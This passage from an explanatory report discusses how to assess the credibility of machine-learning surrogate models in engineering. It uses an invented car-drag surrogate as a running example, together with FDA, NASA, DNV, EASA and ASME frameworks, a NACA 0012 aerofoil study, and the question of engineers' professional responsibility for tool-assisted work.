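| Question of interest | Which of the 1,000 shapes deserve a full simulation? | Is the car's drag coefficient at most 0.235? |
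| Context of use | The surrogate ranks notchbacks at 30 m/s, and engineers simulate the shortlist | The authority receives the surrogate's figure, with no simulation or wind-tunnel test |
| Model influence | Medium for shortlisted shapes, high for discarded ones | High |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | Low: a slightly worse car | High: a false energy figure for every car sold |
| Model risk | Low to medium | High |
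| Rigour | 30 random checks in each trusted cell of the validity map, and a sample of the discards | Verified simulations, wind-tunnel tests of very similar cars and an error bar on the final figure |

The surrogate is the same in both columns, so calling it "credible" without naming a use means little.

Suppose the surrogate predicts 0.231 for the finished car, 0.004 below the limit. In a trusted cell of the validity map, errors could be as large as 0.010, and up to 10% of the notchbacks could have larger ones. That is accurate enough to discard poor shapes, but not to establish that this car meets the limit. These errors were also measured only against a simulation, while the authority is concerned with the physical car. To address both problems, the carmaker would have to run the simulation and the wind-tunnel test that it hoped to avoid.

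### The FDA framework and its status

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices, has proposed a similar procedure for AI. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, applies to AI models whose output supports a regulatory decision about a medicine. *FDA Issues Detailed Guidance for Biopharma Industry*, a summary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, describes seven steps for establishing the credibility of a model's output in one context of use. A company defines the question and the context of use and assesses the model risk, much as in V&V 40. It then plans the credibility work, carries it out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate.

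The draft also has a section on keeping a model credible throughout its life, which matters because performance can drift. Another law firm's review, Sterne Kessler's *AI IP Year in Review*, lists drift as a problem, along with biased datasets and opaque models. The draft does not cover drug discovery, the nearest equivalent in medicine to a concept stage. A separate draft from the same month covers devices that contain AI.

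The document is labelled "Nonbinding Recommendations" and "Not for Implementation". In 2026, Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* listed it as still awaiting finalisation. It was probably still a draft that autumn, because the entries dated 4 September to 20 October 2026 in FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* are final guidance on other subjects. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the departures of the agency's commissioner and its chief AI officer had made the pace of its AI work uncertain. In November, FDA (2026) described a regulatory framework as a key priority. Searches for it may need the term "super intelligence", which US agencies now use instead of "artificial intelligence" under an executive order.

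The FDA and the European Medicines Agency have agreed on ten principles for AI in drug development, dated January 2026 in the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*. According to Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026), the principles are voluntary and include a clear context of use and a risk-based approach.

### NASA, DNV and European aviation

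NASA-STD-7009 is NASA's standard for models and simulations in general. Analysts rate a model on factors such as its validation, the quality of its input data and the robustness of its results, and report the ratings to decision-makers. The standard is binding only on projects and contracts for which NASA requires it. DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and energy installations, publishes DNV-RP-0665, a recommended practice for machine-learning applications. Companies follow it by choice or because a contract cites it.

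The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has concentrated on AI that helps to fly, direct or maintain aircraft. *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), which three contractors wrote for EASA, tests methods on speech recognition for air traffic control, automated damage inspection and collision avoidance for drones. Developers start by describing the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the system has to work, and use it to specify the data they need. A dataset is complete if it covers that domain, and representative if its mix of cases matches the mix in use. The trained model's errors then help developers find problems in the data.

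The contractors identified more than 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness. No single method they tested was sufficient, and none could separate the effects of even a few of these factors, so an expert still has to interpret the results. Collision avoidance is an unusually favourable case because the model has to reproduce existing lookup tables, so developers can check it entry by entry, whereas no comparable table covers every possible car body.

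AI inside a product also has less time for checks than AI used in design. A driver-assistance system has to react to a doubtful input at once, whereas the carmaker can send a doubtful shape to a simulation and wait 20 hours for the result. The National Academies explain that a safety-critical system should ideally detect when it has left its operating domain and refuse to operate, but the detector may itself be a trained model that makes mistakes.

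| Document | Status | Coverage of design tools |
|---|---|---|
| V&V 40 | Voluntary standard | Yes, for medical devices |
| FDA draft of January 2025 | Nonbinding draft | Only if the output supports a regulatory decision on a medicine |
| European and US principles of January 2026 | Voluntary | Yes, for medicines |
| NASA-STD-7009 | Binding where NASA requires it | Yes, as part of models in general |
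| DNV-RP-0665 | Voluntary unless a contract cites it | In principle, as machine-learning applications |
| EASA report | Research, not binding | No, only AI in aviation products and operations |

None of these documents obliges the carmaker to do anything about its drag surrogate.

### What ASME's machine-learning subcommittee has published

ASME's VVUQ 70 subcommittee works on the verification and validation of machine learning. It would be the natural source of a standard for surrogate models, but ASME's list of published and forthcoming standards contains nothing from it.

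Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who chairs the subcommittee, writes in a conference abstract, *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, that the group now gives priority to a credibility framework for machine-learned models. His own proposal covers only models that predict physical quantities, which would include drag. It begins with axioms, statements that must be true of any credible model, and assessors decide whether they can reasonably demonstrate each one.

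Kaizer chose this approach because most current frameworks rely on experts' experience of past errors, so they may miss new kinds of error. He also treats a physics-based model as a special case of a data-driven one, in which engineers have knowledge beyond what is in the data. This is still a proposal and not a standard, but if other engineers accept his view, one framework could cover both the surrogate and the solver behind it.

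### Sixteen recommendations and four domains

*Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025) adapts established simulation practice to models that learn, improve or speed up physical simulations. It contains 16 recommendations in four groups.

| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Problem definition | (1) State the model's purpose and the prior knowledge behind it. (2) Specify its verification, calibration, validation and application domains. (3) Choose the quantities to predict. (4) Document the model's structure. |
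| Verification | (5) Test the code on idealised problems. (6) Test accuracy on realistic benchmarks. |
| Validation | (7) Calibrate with probabilities. (8) Validate against the needs of the purpose. (9) Quantify the uncertainty of predictions. |
| Continuous credibility building | (10) Document the data and (11) their processing. (12) Measure sensitivity to training choices, such as random starting values. (13) Document how developers chose the model's settings. (14) Test the software and make results reproducible. (15) Compare the model with alternatives. (16) Explain how it makes predictions. |

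Recommendation 2 matters most for training-data scope. Developers should state a *domain*, a set of conditions such as shapes, speeds and timescales, for each stage of the work. Jakeman and colleagues illustrate this with a model of the Humboldt Glacier in Greenland. The right-hand column applies it to the carmaker.

| Domain | Glacier | Drag surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: does the model reproduce known solutions? | Simple ice-sheet problems | Simulated notchbacks kept out of training |
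| Calibration: which uncertain inputs fit the observations? | The glacier's surface speed | Wind-tunnel tests of one existing saloon |
| Validation: does the calibrated model match other observations? | Recent movement of the line where the ice begins to float | Wind-tunnel tests of other saloons |
| Application: what will the model predict? | Change in the glacier's mass by 2100 | The stylists' 1,000 shapes |

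Supporting data usually become scarcer towards the bottom of the table, and nobody can yet measure the glacier's state in 2100. Listing the domains side by side exposes mismatches before anyone runs the surrogate, for example if the 1,000 shapes include fastbacks but the other three rows contain only notchbacks. Because the domains can differ, Jakeman and colleagues say that passing validation is not enough for final acceptance, which must depend on accuracy in the application domain.

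They also note that a design model needs accurate predictions only along the path that the optimiser takes. This is true but harder to apply, because engineers do not know that path in advance. The application domain of a design tool should therefore include every shape that the search can reach.

Recommendation 15 includes counting all the computing time. Jakeman and colleagues object to developers who dismiss the time needed for training as "offline". At 20 hours each, the carmaker's 500 training simulations took 10,000 hours. The checks described in the previous section bring the total to 12,500 hours, compared with 20,000 for simulating all 1,000 shapes. The surrogate saves 38% of the time if the carmaker uses it for only one project, and the saving grows with every later project that can use the same training data.

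Publications rarely include such accounting. A survey that Jakeman and colleagues cite found that 79% of 76 papers on machine learning for fluid equations relied on weak comparisons to claim that they beat standard methods. The 16 recommendations would not prevent this by themselves, because they are only advice. The four researchers who wrote them present them as the start of a discussion and leave each project's stakeholders to set the accuracy limits.

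### A surrogate for the NACA 0012 aerofoil

In *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model Predictions on NACA 0012 Airfoil*, Kirsch, Rider and Fathi (2024) fully assessed a small surrogate model that predicts a wing section's lift and drag from the Reynolds number and the angle at which the section meets the air. The section, the NACA 0012, is symmetrical and has published wind-tunnel data. They trained the surrogate on simulations at Reynolds numbers of 2, 6 and 8.95 million and angles from −10° to 10°. They left out steeper angles partly because separated flow strongly affects lift near 15° and some simulations there did not converge, so the training data end near a change in the physics.

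They followed ASME's standard for fluid dynamics, V&V 20, and added a term for the surrogate:

$$E = S - D, \qquad U = \sqrt{U_{\text{num}}^2 + U_{\text{input}}^2 + U_D^2 + U_{\text{surr}}^2}$$

$S$ is the prediction and $D$ is the wind-tunnel measurement, so $E$ is the observed error. The other terms are uncertainties, stated at 95% confidence, from the simulation's mesh, its inputs, the measurement and the surrogate. The model's real error should lie between $E - U$ and $E + U$.

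Suppose the surrogate predicts a drag coefficient of 0.231 for a car and the wind tunnel gives 0.240, so $E$ is −0.009. If the four uncertainties are 0.002, 0.002, 0.001 and 0.004, then $U$ is 0.005. The surrogate's prediction is therefore too low by between 0.004 and 0.014. Because this range excludes zero, the engineers have found a real error, which they may be able to correct.

Kirsch and colleagues found such errors over much of the range. The surrogate was usually within 20% of the measurements, and most of the exceptions were for lift near 0°, where lift is close to zero. Its errors closely followed those of the simulations, so most of the error came from the solver, and a more accurate surrogate would hardly have helped. At a Reynolds number of 4 million, for which the team had measurements but no simulations, the surrogate did about as well as at the Reynolds numbers in its training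 data.

The error bars were too narrow, however, and missed most of the measurements. One reason may be that Kirsch and colleagues did not estimate the input uncertainty. They also took the surrogate's uncertainty from the variation between 100 training runs, which cannot reveal an error that every run shares. They did not test the surrogate outside the training ranges, so the study supports its use only for this wing section within those ranges.

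*Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction on NACA 0012 Airfoil* (2024), a set of slides on the same study, presents a *datasheet* for the dataset. It records the data's origin, purpose, strengths and limitations, so users depend less on the developer's memory. In the wind-tunnel tests, the experimenters applied grit to the wing to make the flow turbulent. Wrapping the grit around the front of the wing lowered the highest ratio of lift to drag by 20–30% compared with placing it a short way back. Users of a file labelled only "NACA 0012, wind tunnel" can't tell where the grit was.

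### A one-page statement of limits

A datasheet describes the data, but an engineer judging a shape also needs guidance on what to do with the prediction. The carmaker can put the description and the guidance on one page. The statement below uses the invented results from earlier sections, including the validity map.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Tool | Drag surrogate, version 1. The aerodynamics group maintains this page. |
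| Intended decision | Discarding notchback shapes at the concept stage. Do not use its figures for range estimates, approval documents or training other models. |
| Training data | 500 simulated notchbacks at 30 m/s, with rear windows at 20–35° and boot lids of 300–600 mm. One solver, one set of settings, nominal shapes only. |
| Trusted | Notchbacks at 15–35 m/s, apart from the combinations listed as untested. |
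| Untrusted | Notchbacks at 35–45 m/s. Estatebacks and fastbacks at 15–35 m/s. |
| Untested | Estatebacks and fastbacks above 35 m/s. Covered wheels. Windows at 20–25° with boot lids over 500 mm, and windows at 30–35° with boot lids under 400 mm. |
| Error limit | Within 0.010 of a full simulation. In each trusted speed range, 30 random checks found no failure, so the failure rate is below 10% with 95% confidence. The difference between simulation and wind tunnel is extra. |
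| Discard rule | Discard a trusted shape only if its prediction is more than 0.020 above the lowest prediction for a trusted shape. |
| Warning signal | Leverage above 0.018, calculated from window angle and boot-lid length. Simulate any flagged shape before discarding it. |
| Required checks | Simulate every shortlisted shape and five random discards. Simulate at least five fastbacks or estatebacks before dropping either body style. Test a prototype in the wind tunnel before releasing the tooling. |
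| Expiry | When anyone retrains the surrogate or changes the solver or its settings, and in any case after 12 months. |

Untested and untrusted regions call for the same action now but different work later. Further checks might show that the surrogate is reliable in an untested region, while an untrusted region needs a better surrogate.

The word *trusted* appears twice in the discard rule because an unreliable prediction for one shape could eliminate good designs of another. If a fastback had the lowest predicted drag, but the surrogate had underestimated its drag by 0.030, a rule based on that prediction could remove most of the good notchbacks.

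### What suppliers disclose

How much of this page a customer can fill in depends on who trained the tool. A carmaker that trains commercial software on its own simulations already has the information for the training-data row. If it uses a surrogate trained on a public dataset such as DrivAerML, it can look up the body style, the parameters and the solver settings. With a commercial language model, it will usually have to leave that row almost blank. Marketing material, such as SimScale's promise of a "validated design", is a poor substitute for information about the training data.

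Suppliers have a legitimate reason to keep their training data secret when it includes other customers' unreleased products, but they could still disclose its scope. A competitor could not reconstruct a car from the range of window angles in the data, or from a table counting the training cars with each combination of window and boot lid. A carmaker buying a surrogate can therefore reasonably ask for those ranges and counts, the solver settings, the error on each held-out body style, and notice before every version change.

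If the supplier refuses, the carmaker can run its own checks and use them to fill in the trusted regions and the error limit. It cannot calculate leverage from the training data, but it can measure how far a new shape lies from the shapes it has checked. The resulting trusted region may be narrower than the region where the tool is reliable, and the carmaker has to pay for every check.

### Signing work that a tool helped to produce

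In many countries, the law requires a licensed engineer to sign the design of a building or bridge and take responsibility for it. Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *Practical applications of AI in engineering design*, by two licensed engineers at the American consultancy IMEG, argues that this engineer remains responsible for every decision, whether or not AI assisted. The article advises firms to verify the accuracy and source of AI output and to leave final design decisions to people. It cites the US National Society of Professional Engineers' code of ethics, which emphasises competence and public safety. The code allows engineers to sign only work that they have directed and controlled, in subjects they are competent in, and makes no exception for work done by software.

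IMEG's own chatbot answers only from libraries that the firm's senior engineers maintain, so staff can trace an answer to its source. This makes retrieved facts easier to check, but the chatbot may still apply them incorrectly, and IMEG still requires an engineer to review the result.

Regulators have taken a similar view of companies. Mondaq's *FDA Moves On Two Fronts* (2026) describes an April 2026 FDA warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used an AI tool to write product specifications and manufacturing procedures. When inspectors found gaps in the company's process validation, its representatives allegedly said that the tool's output had not included the requirements, but the FDA still held the company accountable.

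It is harder to say whether an engineer can take responsibility for a tool whose training data is secret. Engineers already sign work based on commercial solvers whose source code they have never seen, so secrecy alone can't be the objection. But a solver's manual states its equations and assumptions, so an engineer who reads that a solver treats air as incompressible knows not to use it near the speed of sound. A surrogate with undisclosed training data comes with no comparable statement, and its user may be unable to recognise a case it cannot handle.

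The engineer can still take responsibility for a particular result after confirming it with a reference evaluation, because the signature is then based on that evaluation. To take responsibility for unchecked results, the engineer needs evidence of how the tool performs on that kind of design, such as a validity map made from the engineer's own checks on the same version of the tool. An engineer who has neither is relying on the supplier's assurances, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to direct and control the work.

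An engineer's signature protects the public from an unsafe product and covers only the design that goes forward. Most US states also exempt manufacturers' employees from licensing, so the carmaker's aerodynamicists may never sign a design as licensed engineers. No professional rule requires anyone to account for the 900 or more shapes that the surrogate eliminates. If the carmaker wants someone to answer for those shapes, it has to name that person itself, and the statement of limits is a sensible place to do it.
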